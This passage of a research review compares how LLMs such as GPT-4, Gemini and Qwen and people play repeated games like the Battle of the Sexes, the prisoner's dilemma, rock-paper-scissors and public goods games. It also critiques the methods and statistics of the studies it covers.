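| Both choose at random (mixed equilibrium) | 41 | 41 |

Insisting on one's favourite option helps only if the partner gives way. With a partner who alternates, insisting earns 50 points and following the alternation earns 85, so even a completely selfish player should follow. In the random equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, which gives the other player the same expected score from either option (10 × 7/17 = 7 × 10/17, or about 4.1 points a round). The players then match in only 48 per cent of rounds.

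Once two players are taking turns, neither gains by breaking the pattern, because a player who does gets nothing in that round instead of 7 or 10 points. This is as true in the last round as in the first, so backward induction does not undermine turn-taking the way it undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Starting is harder, because players who cannot talk have to work out from each other's moves that they are alternating and whose turn it is.

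Akata and colleagues cite several studies in which people often arrived at turn-taking in this game. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone, in which the two players scored only when they made different choices, with one getting 3 points and the other 2. Some pairs alternated almost perfectly, and turn-taking was much more common in a dynamic version of the game. Since not every human pair alternates, a pair of LLMs that fails to do so does not necessarily differ from people. It would be a clearer sign of a difference if an LLM ignored a partner who was already alternating.

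### Strong scores and a long memory for defection

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning, and the experimenters set the randomness of their answers to zero. The models played one another and themselves for ten rounds in each of many 2×2 games, which have two players with two options each. The article reports 1,224 repeated games, although the 2023 draft gives the same number for only three models.

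The table shows scores for the six families of games. A score of 100 means that the model earned as much as it could have if both players had acted in its favour in every round.

| Family | What defines it | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One outcome is best for both players | 99 | 92 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Self-interest conflicts with the joint interest | 87 | 73 |
| Unfair | One player can always win by playing correctly | 84 | 64 |
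| Cyclic | No pair of choices is stable | 81 | 63 |
| Biased | Matching pays, but the players prefer different matches | 80 | 63 |
| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 76 | 49 |

GPT-4 had the highest score in every family of games, though sometimes by less than one point. Akata and colleagues conclude that LLMs do well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination. The family scores are weak evidence that LLMs coordinate badly. In the Battle of the Sexes, which belongs to the biased family, two players who take turns perfectly score only 85, because each gets their favourite option half the time. GPT-4 scored 80 in the biased family, not far below that.

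Games against scripted partners are more informative. In the prisoner's dilemma (T = 10, R = 8, P = 5, S = 0), one scripted partner always cooperated, one always defected, and one defected only in round 1. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the partner that always cooperated and with a copy of itself. When the third partner defected in round 1, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, a strategy known as grim trigger. This earned GPT-4 90 points, compared with 72 if it had gone back to cooperating at once, and left its partner with 10 points instead of 82.

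GPT-4's play was "unforgiving" but not "selfish", although Akata and colleagues use both words to describe it. Continuing to defect against the script that defected once did earn GPT-4 the most points, because that script never retaliated. But defection would also have earned the most against the script that always cooperated, and GPT-4 cooperated with it throughout, earning 80 points instead of 100. GPT-4 also did not change its behaviour in the last round or when the experimenters varied the probability of another round, although a player concerned only with its own points would have.

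GPT-4 still held a grudge when the experimenters reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, or lengthened the game. In the main set of variations, which combined different letters and units, both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds, except in two versions that used coins. Explaining the defection had more effect. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again in round 3. People also forgive more readily when they know this. When told that its partner would defect only once, however, GPT-4 defected in every round.

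### GPT-4 with an alternating partner

In the Battle of the Sexes, one scripted partner always chose football, one always chose ballet, and one alternated, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds with the alternating partner, so they matched in five. It earned 50 points, but could have earned 85, or close to it, by alternating too.

The result was the same for every combination of letters and units, and with both cover stories. When the experimenters gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it switched to choosing that one every time and never alternated.

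GPT-4 was less consistent with a stubborn partner. It gave way in six rounds out of ten as player 1, when its partner always chose ballet, but never as player 2, when its partner always chose football. The incentives are the same in both roles, so the difference must come from the presentation, such as which letter stood for the favourite. The published rates for each pairing are all multiples of 10 per cent, as a single ten-round game would produce, so small differences between pairings mean little.

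### Predicting the partner and acting on the prediction

GPT-4 might have ignored the alternation because it did not recognise it, so Akata and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, GPT-4 played the game and also predicted its partner's next move, and its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. In the other, it read the record of a game between two other players and correctly predicted the alternating player's next move from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore identify the pattern by the middle of the game but did not act on it, so judging it only by its choices would underestimate what it could do.

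The gap may have arisen because the prompt in the ordinary game didn't ask for a prediction, and a one-letter answer left the model no room to write one before choosing. Akata and colleagues therefore tried a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting (SCoT), which asks the model to predict the other player's move and then choose its own in light of that prediction.

As player 1, GPT-4 with SCoT began to alternate in round 5 and matched the alternating partner in eight of ten rounds. A player that insisted on football for four rounds and then followed its own correct predictions would be expected to get the same result. The coordination also raised both players' scores, GPT-4's from 50 to 71 points and its partner's from 35 to 65.

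But the improvement depended on GPT-4's role. As player 2, it matched the alternating partner in three rounds out of ten with SCoT, compared with five without it. Two copies of GPT-4 that both used SCoT matched in every round without ever taking turns. They always chose player 1's favourite, so player 1 earned 100 points and player 2 earned 70.

The method has no built-in tendency towards fairness. If a player expects their partner to choose football, the best reply is football, whoever benefited last time. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows mathematically that if all players predict the next move and respond best to that prediction, and their predictions eventually become accurate, play settles into Nash equilibria of the single round. In the Battle of the Sexes, any matching choice is such an equilibrium, so one player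 can get the better deal for ever.

### People playing with GPT-4

Akata and colleagues then recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds of each game. One group played against ordinary GPT-4 and the other against GPT-4 with SCoT. All participants knew that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, and after each game they guessed which it was. They earned one cent per point on top of a fixed payment.

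In the Battle of the Sexes, people scored more points with the SCoT version and matched it more often. The regression coefficient for matching is 0.33 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 0.51). If this is a difference in log-odds, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, it would raise a matching rate of 50 per cent to about 58 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, SCoT slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

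People also mistook the SCoT version for a human more often than they did ordinary GPT-4. The article shows the shares only in a bar chart. Its estimate of the difference is 0.54, but the confidence interval printed beside it, 0.05 to 0.42, does not contain that estimate. The same interval appears with the result for mutual cooperation, which suggests a copying error. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

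*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the opponents as pre-computed strategies derived from GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers had no randomness, 1,023 stored replies would cover everything a participant could do in ten rounds and give the same result as live play. A fixed list of ten moves, however, could not react to the participant.

A more important limit is that participants never played with each other. The experiment shows that people coordinate better with one version of GPT-4 than with another, but not how either version compares with a human partner.

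### Do newer models take turns?

Models released since GPT-4 often coordinate well by the end of a repeated game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), LLM agents with assigned personalities played the Battle of the Sexes with each other, and every model's coordination improved gradually over the rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

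*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that agents coordinated less overall in this game when they could exchange messages, even though they could have used the messages to propose taking turns. This is only tentative evidence that communication reduces coordination, because the results varied a great deal between models and languages, and the researchers ran fewer games than in their prisoner's dilemma experiment to save computing costs.

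Some models still have trouble coordinating when they cannot learn from earlier rounds. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same model in single-round games without communication. Several open-weight models did better than the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most of the two-player games, but open-weight models fell below it in the Battle of the Sexes, where two identical players who both insist on their favourite never match. A single round cannot test turn-taking, but the result shows that conflict over who gets the better deal still causes difficulty.

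The *Reasonably reasoning* experiment tested a 2026 model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in a much longer game. Two copies played at least 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the game 20 times. The copies always matched in rounds 190 to 200, both with SCoT and with the model's reasoning switched off. But they could have matched either by taking turns or by one copy always giving way.

In another test, the prompt described a cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. Neither plain prompting nor SCoT produced that pattern in any of the final rounds. A third method succeeded every time. It had the model infer its partner's strategy, and then simulated future rounds to choose a reply.

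This looks like evidence that simple prompting still fails at turn-taking, but the score of zero is puzzling. The paper lists both taking turns and sticking to one option as cooperative equilibria of this game. If the required pattern was turn-taking, a pair that always chose the same option would have agreed with it in about half the rounds. A score of zero means that the copies alternated out of step, failed to match, or settled on the wrong option when the required pattern did not involve turns.

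Affonso's test is the closest later counterpart to the original. It used the same payoffs of 10 and 7 and included a partner scripted to alternate. But Affonso reports only how often each model matched across six coordination games combined. One of these is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so even a high combined rate is weak evidence of turn-taking. However, Affonso has published the round-by-round choices, which anyone could use to check whether a model's choices follow the alternating partner's, and whether they do so in both roles.

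## Do LLMs learn an opponent's pattern as people do?

In repeated rock-paper-scissors, some LLMs find the pattern in an opponent's play faster than people do. Two players who choose at random each win a third of the rounds, and a player can do consistently better only by predicting the opponent's next move. In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could predict an alternating partner's moves and still not act on the prediction. The same failure in rock-paper-scissors would lead directly to a poor win rate.

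Early LLMs were bad at learning an opponent's pattern. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had LLMs play ten rounds against opponents that followed one of four simple patterns. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, while GPT-4 could model an opponent in a basic way but was still worse than people. Wang and colleagues then compared people with later models over much longer games.

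### The people, the models and the bots

The human data come from *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (Brockbank and Vul, 2024). They cover 129,087 choices by 411 people in 300-round games against bots, simple programs that choose moves by a rule. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.67 points a round. Most people played one game, but the appendix lists 496 games, so some must have played more.

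Seven of the 15 bots follow a fixed rule in 90 per cent of rounds. In the table, a step forward means going to the move that beats the one before it (rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock).

| Fixed bots | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Step forward (bot 1) or back (bot 2) from its own last move |
| 3 and 4 | Play the move that beats the opponent's last move (bot 3) or copy that move (bot 4) |
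| 5 and 6 | Repeat, step forward or step back, depending on whether it won, lost or tied |
| 7 | As for bots 5 and 6, but depending also on which step it took last time |

The other eight bots adapt to the player. Each one counts how often certain patterns occur in the player's moves, uses the counts to predict the next move, and plays whatever beats the prediction. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) describes one of the simplest, which counts how often the player repeats a move, steps forward or steps back. Suppose the counts are 40, 35 and 25, and the player has just played rock. The bot predicts rock again and plays paper, so the player would win by stepping back to scissors. A player who understood the rule could step back every time and win 15 rounds in a row, at which point that count would also reach 40.

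Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each bot, for a total of 90,000 choices per model. The researchers ran the games in November and December 2025 and used the models' default reasoning settings. They disclose that they all worked for Google, which makes the Gemini models.

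### Win rates

People and LLMs had difficulty with broadly the same bots, but the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues show the win rates only in charts, so the table describes them in words. A player who always anticipated a fixed bot's rule would win 90 per cent of rounds.

| | Against the fixed bots | Against the two hardest adaptive bots | Over the course of a game |
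|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 | Above people overall, especially against bots 5 and 6 | Slightly above one third | Rose quickly to a near-optimal level |
| People | Near one third against bots 5, 6 and 7 | Below one third | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| GPT OSS 120B | Near one third against bots 5, 6 and 7 | Below one third | Fell |

Wang and colleagues attribute most of the LLMs' lead to faster learning, because people eventually reached a similar win rate. But people probably caught up only against the easier bots. Their win rate against bots 5 and 6 was close to chance over the whole game, so they are unlikely to have played near-optimally for long at the end, and many may never have found the rule.

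A win rate below one third means that the bot was exploiting the player, who could have done better by choosing at random. The two hardest adaptive bots exploited both people and GPT OSS 120B. The stronger LLMs did only slightly better than random play, although a player who tracked these bots' counts could have exploited them. In this part of the experiment, the stronger LLMs were better at being unpredictable than at exploiting a bot designed to predict their moves.

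GPT OSS 120B did worse as the game went on, even though each round gave it more evidence about its opponent. People did not get worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could not make good use of a long record of earlier rounds.

Much of the contrast with Fan and colleagues' results probably reflects progress, but the two experiments also differ. A pattern of three moves repeats only three times in ten rounds, and the later models could reason at length before each answer. Wang and colleagues also hypothesise that LLMs have improved similarly in theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and want. One reason to doubt this is that, in earlier work they describe, GPT-4 matched people on classic theory-of-mind tests while it was still worse than people at rock-paper-scissors, so success in one does not reliably indicate success in the other.

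### How AlphaEvolve finds a behavioural model

A win rate measures how well a player did but not how the player chose. To study how players chose, Wang and colleagues looked for a behavioural model of each one, a program that predicts the next choice from the history of play. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. Researchers usually write such models by hand and base them on theories of human behaviour, which might miss whatever is peculiar to LLMs.

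After each round, every candidate program receives the player's move, the opponent's move and the points, and updates a stored record. It then gives a probability for each of the player's three possible next moves. The starting program ignores its inputs and gives each move a probability of one third, which is the Nash equilibrium.

AlphaEvolve works with two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop leaves the code alone and fits its parameters, of which there can be at most ten. A parameter might set how quickly old rounds lose influence, for example. The fit makes the player's actual moves as probable as possible under the program, by minimising

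L(θ) = −Σ log Pr(next move | history, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over all rounds of all games. The researchers repeated the fit from up to ten random starting points, because a single attempt can get stuck at a poor solution.

The outer loop changes the program's code. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the current program, a few earlier ones and their scores, and proposes an edit. The inner loop then fits the edited program's parameters, and AlphaEvolve scores the result and bases further edits on the good programs. The search can therefore add a new kind of memory or a new learning rule, whereas ordinary model fitting can only adjust the numbers in a formula chosen in advance.

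The score has two parts. The first is the normalised likelihood, which is roughly the typical probability the program gave to the player's actual move. Random guessing scores 0.333. The researchers calculate it by cross-validation, which means fitting the parameters on half of the games, scoring the program on the other half, then swapping the halves. This penalises a program that only memorises the games it was fitted to.

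The other part of the score is simplicity. Wang and colleagues measure it with Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that estimates how much work a program takes to understand:

E = (η₁/2) × (N₂/η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂).

N₁ counts all the operators in the code and N₂ all the operands, while η₁ and η₂ count only the distinct ones. The expression a + b × a has two operators, both distinct, and three operands, two of them distinct. Its effort is therefore 1 × 1.5 × 5 × 2 = 15. Longer programs with more kinds of operation score higher.

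Programs that predict better are often more complicated, so the search produces a range of programs. Wang and colleagues discard any program if another is both simpler and at least as accurate. From the rest, they choose the simplest one whose likelihood is within 0.005 of the highest.

In the prompt printed in their appendix, Wang and colleagues ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for models of "human behavior" and describe the players as humans. They present it as the prompt for two-player games in general. If they also used it for the LLMs' games, it would have biased the search for models of the LLMs' behavior towards ideas from human psychology, although the programs could still depart from them.

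### How well the programs predict

Wang and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's most accurate programs with three other behavioural models. The first was the Nash equilibrium, and the second was an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, a standard model of how people learn in games. This version keeps a separate set of preferences for every possible sequence of the last two rounds. The third was a recurrent neural network, a flexible statistical model that can learn patterns over time but is hard to interpret.

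The AlphaEvolve programs predicted every player better than the Nash equilibrium and the learning model did. They did about as well as the neural network on people and GPT OSS 120B, and better on the other three LLMs. This is reassuring, because a flexible network might have found patterns that a readable program missed. But the networks were small, with 8 or 16 units per layer, so their results don't show how predictable the players were in principle. The researchers also used the evaluation games to pick the best of three attempts for each method, which slightly inflates the reported scores.

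They then tested each of the simpler programs on the other players' games, refitting the parameters for each new player. The test therefore measured whether a program's structure suited that player, not whether the same parameter values did. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's games.

| Program developed for | Likelihood on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games | Share of the best program's gain over random guessing |
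|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | 100% |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.506 | 99% |
| People | 0.476 | 82% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 | 40% |

The program developed for people predicts Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly worse than Gemini's own program does, and the LLM programs likewise predict people worse than the human program does. But the last column, calculated from the scores, shows that the human program still achieves about four-fifths of the possible gain in predicting Gemini. A model built for people can therefore predict most of what these programs can predict about Gemini's play.

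The three stronger LLMs resemble one another more closely. Their programs differ most on GPT 5.1's games, and even there the gap is only 0.017. This similarity is notable because the models come from two competing companies, but all three played the same bots, and any player who learns to beat a bot will make many of the same moves.

### What the programs track

Each of the five programs has a value table and an opponent model. The value table stores how well each move has worked so far, and the program favours moves with high values. The opponent model stores how often the opponent has made each move, and may break this down by what the opponent did before. The table below lists the main differences between the programs.

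| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT 5.1 | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the opponent model | 3 | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 |
| What they track | How often the opponent plays each move | How often each move follows each other move | How often each move follows each pair of moves | How often the opponent plays each move |
| Numbers in the value table | 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 |
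| Learns from moves not chosen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Players can learn from moves they didn't choose, because the opponent's move reveals what every option would have earned. If a player chooses rock and the opponent plays paper, the player loses a point but learns that scissors would have won 3. The program for people updates only the value of rock, whereas the Gemini and GPT 5.1 programs also update the values of paper and scissors. GPT OSS 120B's program updates the unchosen moves more crudely, lowering their values when the chosen move does better than expected and raising them when it does worse.

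Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger LLMs' higher win rates to their larger models of the opponent. Bot 1, for example, steps forward 90 per cent of the time, and we assume it takes each of the other two options 5 per cent of the time. Over a long game it plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. A player who counts only these frequencies expects each move a third of the time, so no reply is better than any other. The player earns about 0.67 points a round, the same as by guessing.

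A player who tracks transitions learns that paper follows rock 90 per cent of the time. After the bot plays rock, the player chooses scissors. This beats paper, loses to a second rock and ties with scissors, so it earns

0.90 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) + 0.05 × 0 = 2.65 points a round.

Over 300 rounds, the totals are about 795 points and 200 points. Giving recent rounds more weight when counting frequencies can lower the score further. In the extreme case, the player expects the bot to repeat its last move. After the bot plays rock, the player chooses paper, but the bot usually plays paper next too, so they tie. This strategy earns only 0.10 points a round.

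GPT 5.1's larger table would not help any further against this bot, because the move before last adds no information. It would slow learning a little, because the player has to gather evidence on nine pairs of moves instead of three single moves. A longer memory helps only when the opponent's rule depends on equally many past moves.

### Does the larger opponent model explain the higher win rates?

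People did learn to beat bots like bot 1, which the example suggests they could not do by counting frequencies alone. Brockbank and Vul found that people paid "robust and flexible attention" to transitions from one move to the next, exploiting them in their opponents' play and changing them in their own. They had trouble only with more complicated patterns. In 2025, *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, which modelled the same games with an LLM-based agent, described people similarly. So the human program's three numbers, whatever they stand for, cannot be all that people learn about an opponent.

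The program can also learn transitions through its value table. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the table stores a separate value for each move after each combination of the two players' last moves. After the bot plays rock, scissors earns an average of 2.65 points, whatever the player's last move was. Once the values reflect this, the program will favour scissors after rock without predicting that the bot will play paper next.

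Learning this way takes longer because there are nine combinations of last moves, each of which comes up about 33 times in 300 rounds if all are equally common. The human program also learns about only one move each time, while the Gemini programs learn about all three. The Gemini programs' opponent model needs to distinguish only three situations, each of which comes up about 100 times. These differences between the programs could explain why the LLMs learned faster than people and why people still caught up against the easier bots.

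The opponent model less clearly explains the LLMs' advantage against bots 5 and 6, which was their largest. These bots react to the result of the last round. After playing rock, such a bot might play rock again if it won, paper if it lost and scissors if it tied. If the three results are about equally common, each move follows rock about equally often, and a table of transitions shows no pattern. GPT 5.1's table of two-step transitions has the same weakness, because it records only the opponent's moves. To predict the bot, a player has to combine both players' last moves, and the value table is the part of the program that does this.

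The value tables for people, the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 all have 27 numbers, but the published code shows that the one for people works differently. The Gemini programs look up the opponent's last move exactly. The program for people instead blends the values for rock, paper and scissors in proportion to the running frequencies of the opponent's moves. A fitted parameter sets how much weight the latest move gets. If the weight is 0.9, the blend after rock consists almost entirely of the values for rock. If it is 0.2 and the bot steps forward every time, the blend after rock is 41 per cent rock, 33 per cent scissors and 26 per cent paper. A program with a weight of 0.2 could hardly distinguish a win in the previous round from a loss, and would do badly against bots 5 and 6.

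The code also appears to choose moves from this blended table alone, without calculating the best reply to a predicted move, although Wang and colleagues say in their summary that the human program does this. If it does skip this step, the three frequencies are closer to a rough record of the opponent's last few moves than to a model of the opponent.

The scores on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games also suggest that the value table matters more than the opponent model. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B both have an opponent model of three numbers, yet one scored 0.476 and the other 0.403. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between the human program and Gemini's own. The clearest difference between these two programs is the value table, which has 27 numbers in one and 3 in the other. They also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Testing it properly would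 require removing one part of a program at a time and measuring how much worse the program predicted.

Learning from moves not chosen cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT OSS 120B's program includes a form of this learning and the model still played worse than people.

Wang and colleagues call their explanation "likely" in their summary for a general audience, and in the paper they describe the programs as hypotheses, not as the true mechanism. For the LLMs, at least, the programs cannot be the actual mechanism. Each program updates a stored record from round to round, whereas an LLM keeps nothing between rounds and has to find the pattern in the prompt again for every choice. The programs may still predict an LLM's choices well.

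Wang and colleagues had an LLM examine the programs that predicted people and Gemini 2.5 Pro well. It judged that most contained some form of opponent model and nearly all learned values. This is evidence that the programs contain both parts, but it doesn't establish the size of the opponent model. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the payoffs by ten and applied Gemini 2.5 Flash's program to the new games. Its likelihood fell from 0.491 to 0.462, so it kept most of its accuracy.

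The level-k analysis needs similar caution. Wang and colleagues classify all the players as level-1 because every program predicts the opponent without considering that the opponent may be predicting the player. This fits the players' poor results against the hardest adaptive bots. But a simple program without that extra step might also best describe a player who tried to reason one step further and often got it wrong.

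### An average of many people

The human program describes 411 people with one set of parameters. Wang and colleagues could not fit each person separately because most had played only one game. They acknowledge that the program ignores individual differences and that expert players would probably have more sophisticated opponent models. Individual differences are less of a problem in the LLM data, because each model played all 300 of its games with the same prompt.

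Averaging can make people look simpler than they are. Suppose a fifth of them track transitions carefully, and adding a transition table to a program would improve its predictions by 0.02 for them but not for anyone else. The average gain would be about 0.004. The selection rule picks a simpler program if it is within 0.005 of the best, so it would drop the table, even though about 80 people tracked transitions throughout the game.

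The same rule applies to people and LLMs, but a habit that one LLM has in every game easily passes the threshold, while a habit that only some people have may not. The opponent models may therefore differ in size partly because people differ from one another. Fitting separate programs to the people who won most and least often would show how much of the difference this explains, but those groups would be small, with only a few dozen games per bot.

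### What the players could see

Wang and colleagues tried to match the conditions of the human experiment, but the LLMs had one large advantage because their prompt listed every earlier round. By round 300, a model could consult a record of the previous 299. People saw both moves and the result after each round, along with the instructions and a tally of their progress through the game. As described, their screen did not include a record of past moves, so they had to remember them.

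To discover that a bot steps forward after losing and back after a tie, a person must remember moves and results over many rounds while continuing to play. The task depends much less on memory with a written list of past rounds, which the LLMs had and the people did not. Some of the difference in learning speed may therefore come from the list.

The models and people also received different instructions. The models were instructed to use the history to "consider the opponent's strategy", which strongly hinted that there was a strategy to find. People were instead told that their opponent's strategy was fixed. The printed prompt does not mention this, or that the opponent was a bot. It also leaves out points and lists only wins, losses and ties. It is hard to say which group these differences favoured.

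A full record does not help every model. GPT OSS 120B had the same list as the others, but its win rate fell as the list grew. So the stronger LLMs must also have been better at using the record. This comparison doesn't show whether LLMs and people differ in that ability too. Researchers could test that by giving people the written history, or by giving the models only the last few rounds.

LLMs normally have the text of the earlier conversation available, while people often rely on memory. Experiments that give LLMs this advantage are therefore a fair guide to how an LLM will perform against a person in practice, at least for short, simple patterns. They are weaker evidence that LLMs reason more deeply about an opponent than people would with the same information.

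## Why might LLMs and people behave differently?

Having a written list of past rounds in rock-paper-scissors is only one way an LLM's situation differs from a person's. Four explanations for the differences in behaviour recur in the research, and each leads to a prediction that an experiment could test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model repeats textbook solutions from its training text | It plays close to the textbook solution in famous games and less so in unfamiliar ones |
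| Developers train the model to be a helpful assistant | Versions without this training behave more like people |
| The model reads a complete record, while people forget | The difference shrinks if the model sees fewer rounds or people see the record |
| Copies of one model stand in for many different people | Averages may match, but the models vary too little, and mixing different models helps |

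More than one of these can be true at once.

### Teo's hypothesis

The most ambitious argument for recall comes from Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. Teo, an independent researcher in Singapore, proposes that

human choice = baseline + deviation,

LLM choice = baseline.

The baseline is what a fully rational player would choose, usually the Nash equilibrium. People deviate from it because they cannot do all the reasoning it requires, so they rely on rules of thumb. Teo calls the deviation structured, meaning that it varies predictably with the situation. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the sum.

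According to Teo, LLMs are trained on the solutions to famous games and can reproduce them without the reasoning that people find hard. In an unfamiliar game, an LLM would have to work out an answer, and its errors would differ from people's. Teo also predicts that people deviate more against an identifiable opponent than against an anonymous crowd. If so, a repeated game with a fixed partner is one of the worst settings for substituting an LLM for a person.

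Teo supports the hypothesis with a table of earlier comparisons between LLMs and people. Some fit it, such as the beauty contest, where LLMs choose numbers closer to the equilibrium of 0 than people do. Others contradict it. In a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37 per cent for people. The baseline in that game is to defect, so under the hypothesis GPT-3.5 should hardly have cooperated at all.

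Even with a different baseline, the hypothesis can't explain a cooperation rate of 65 per cent. Teo allows for level-k models and models in which players make mistakes but still choose the option with the higher payoff more often. Defection always has the higher payoff in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a level-1 player never cooperates, a level-0 player who chooses at random cooperates half the time, and a player who makes mistakes cooperates less than half the time.

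GPT-3.5 also gave away more than people in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to hand over and the Nash equilibrium is to give nothing. Teo summarises the table by saying that LLMs are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people. But in both of these games, fairer or more cooperative play is further from the Nash equilibrium, and a hypothesis that counts movement in either direction as support is very hard to refute.

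The 65 per cent figure is weak evidence, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and Teo took the number from a web search instead of the study. Later results are mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' single-round games, o1 and DeepSeek R1 never cooperated, as Teo would predict, but Claude 3.5 cooperated more often than people did. The hypothesis may describe some reasoning models, but it isn't true of LLMs in general.

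### The Qwen experiment

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested the more specific idea that an LLM retrieves a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and keeps to it throughout. The experiment used Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each size had a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. Teo tested these models with five temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are), two levels of numerical precision, and three wordings of the game, for a total of 360 combinations.

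One game was a single-round beauty contest, and the other was a ten-round public goods game for groups of four. In the public goods game, each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Teo ran 24 groups for each combination and compared them with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen, Switzerland.

| | People | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
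| Change in contributions per round | −0.91 tokens | +0.13 to +0.24 tokens, depending on size |
| Extra contribution for each extra token the others give | 0.5 to 0.7 (conditional cooperators) | 0.12 to 0.23 (1.5B), 0.25 to 0.34 (7B), 0.47 to 0.70 (32B) |
| Contribution in a marked last round | Partial drop | No drop for the 32B model, except at one temperature |
| Effect of allowing punishment on last-round contributions | About +12 tokens | −0.3 to −2.3 tokens |
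| Average guess in the beauty contest | 36.7 | 44.4 for the 32B model at every temperature |

Human contributions fell by about eight tokens over the game, while the models' contributions stayed roughly flat or rose by one or two. No combination of settings matched the human decline. The few combinations in which contributions fell all used the 3B model with a competitive wording, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens a round.

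Larger models settled at lower contributions in later rounds, closer to the equilibrium of giving nothing. Numerical precision made no consistent difference. Instruction-tuned models opened with higher contributions than base models, and Teo suggests that the extra training makes them more cooperative. But some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the instruction-tuned models had to state a decision, while the base models had to complete a sentence beginning "Round 1: participant P1 places".

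Teo also concludes that larger models reason more deeply. The evidence from the public goods game is reasonably good, because the 32B model responded to the others' contributions about as strongly as people who cooperate conditionally. The evidence from the beauty contest is much weaker. Guesses fell steadily as model size increased only after Teo set aside two of the six models, and the remaining four would be in that order by chance one time in 24.

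The largest excluded model always guessed 44.4, which is 100 × ⅔ × ⅔. It may have followed the first two steps of a common textbook argument and stopped. The first step is that nobody should guess above 66.7, because two-thirds of the average cannot be higher than that. The second is that if nobody does, nobody should guess above 44.4. This would be a different process from level-k reasoning, which starts from an average guess of 50.

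### Copies of one model in a group

Teo interprets the flat contributions as a sign that the models do not revise their beliefs during a game. They could also be flat because every member of a group was a copy of the same model. If four players each start by giving 10 tokens and then give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions stay at 10 even though every player responds fully to the others. If one of the four never gives anything, the other three each give 10, 6.7, 4.4 and 3.0 tokens in the first four rounds. A human group is likely to include someone who gives little, and that alone could start a decline.

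Li and Shirado's results from mixed groups support this explanation, because GPT-4o kept contributing among copies of itself but contributed less when it played with o1. Teo's experiment can't test the explanation because no group mixed different models. Putting one low contributor into each Qwen group would show whether the 32B model's contributions fall as people's do.

A single model's choices also vary too little to match people's. No model size came close to the human distribution of contributions. On average, the share of choices at or below some contribution level differed by 40 to 52 percentage points between models and people. Raising the temperature spread a model's choices more widely around its usual choice, whereas people differ because some are generous, some are selfish and some copy others. When Teo pooled results from models with different settings, a measure of spread rose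 from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. The pooled models may still differ from one another in different ways than people do.

### Recall or calculation?

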